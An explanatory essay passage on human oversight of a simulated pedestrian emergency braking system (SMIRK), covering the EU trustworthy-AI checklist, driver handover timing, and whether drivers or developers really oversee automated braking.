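In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied a voluntary oversight checklist, written by experts appointed by the European Commission, to an early version of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian emergency braking system. They imagined a supplier developing SMIRK for a carmaker and worked out how it would answer the checklist's questions.

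The checklist distinguishes a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision, from a human on the loop, who intervenes during design and monitoring. The researchers put SMIRK in the second category because it brakes without asking the driver and has no procedure for aborting a decision as it happens. They concluded that the supplier's developers need proper training in oversight. In this analysis, people at the supplier oversee the system, and the driver uses the car.

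The researchers assessing SMIRK found most of the questions on human agency relevant but set some aside. SMIRK offers no social interaction, for example, so there is no risk of an unhealthy attachment to it. They also dismissed a question about redress for people the system harms, arguing that the driver remains "ultimately responsible". That argument is inadequate, because a driver's legal responsibility doesn't help a following motorist who has been injured because the car braked needlessly.

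When SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects an image, the system is supposed to hand over to the driver. But the researchers also write that SMIRK doesn't communicate with the driver, so the carmaker would have to pass on the message, perhaps with a dashboard light. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 9 m/s² needs the message at least 2.6 s before the collision to stop in time. SMIRK examines the image only when the collision is less than four seconds away, so even a short delay could make the handover useless.

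### Overseer or last resort

Drivers arguably provide real oversight. They decide what to do after every lane warning, can end a long false braking event and can refuse to use a system they distrust. They also drive all the time, unlike people who only supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. Their argument is about AI agents. It is weaker for AEB, which leaves ordinary braking to the driver, but stronger when the driver also uses lane centring and cruise control.

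The opposing view is that drivers mainly bear the consequences of decisions made during development. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity by people assigned and trained to do it, with the understanding and control needed to intervene. They warn against giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Few drivers receive any training in AEB, and drivers don't choose the braking threshold or the training images. If a network fails to recognize a pedestrian whom the driver hasn't seen either, the driver can't correct the error.

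The second view seems closer to the truth for AEB, and the first for LDW, at least when the driver is awake and the alert comes early enough. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers study many events and redesign or retrain the system. Drivers can also contribute to systemic oversight if their corrections reach the developers.

To identify pedestrians the system missed, Borg and colleagues propose comparing its output with the driver's own braking. They think the driver would have to report unnecessary braking, by voice or with a feedback button. Pressing the accelerator just after braking begins would also be a useful hint, and Li Auto's cars already record it. The event data recorder that EU law requires is little help because it has to store data only from around the time of a collision. If the driver overrides false braking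 in time and nobody crashes, the recorder may not record it.
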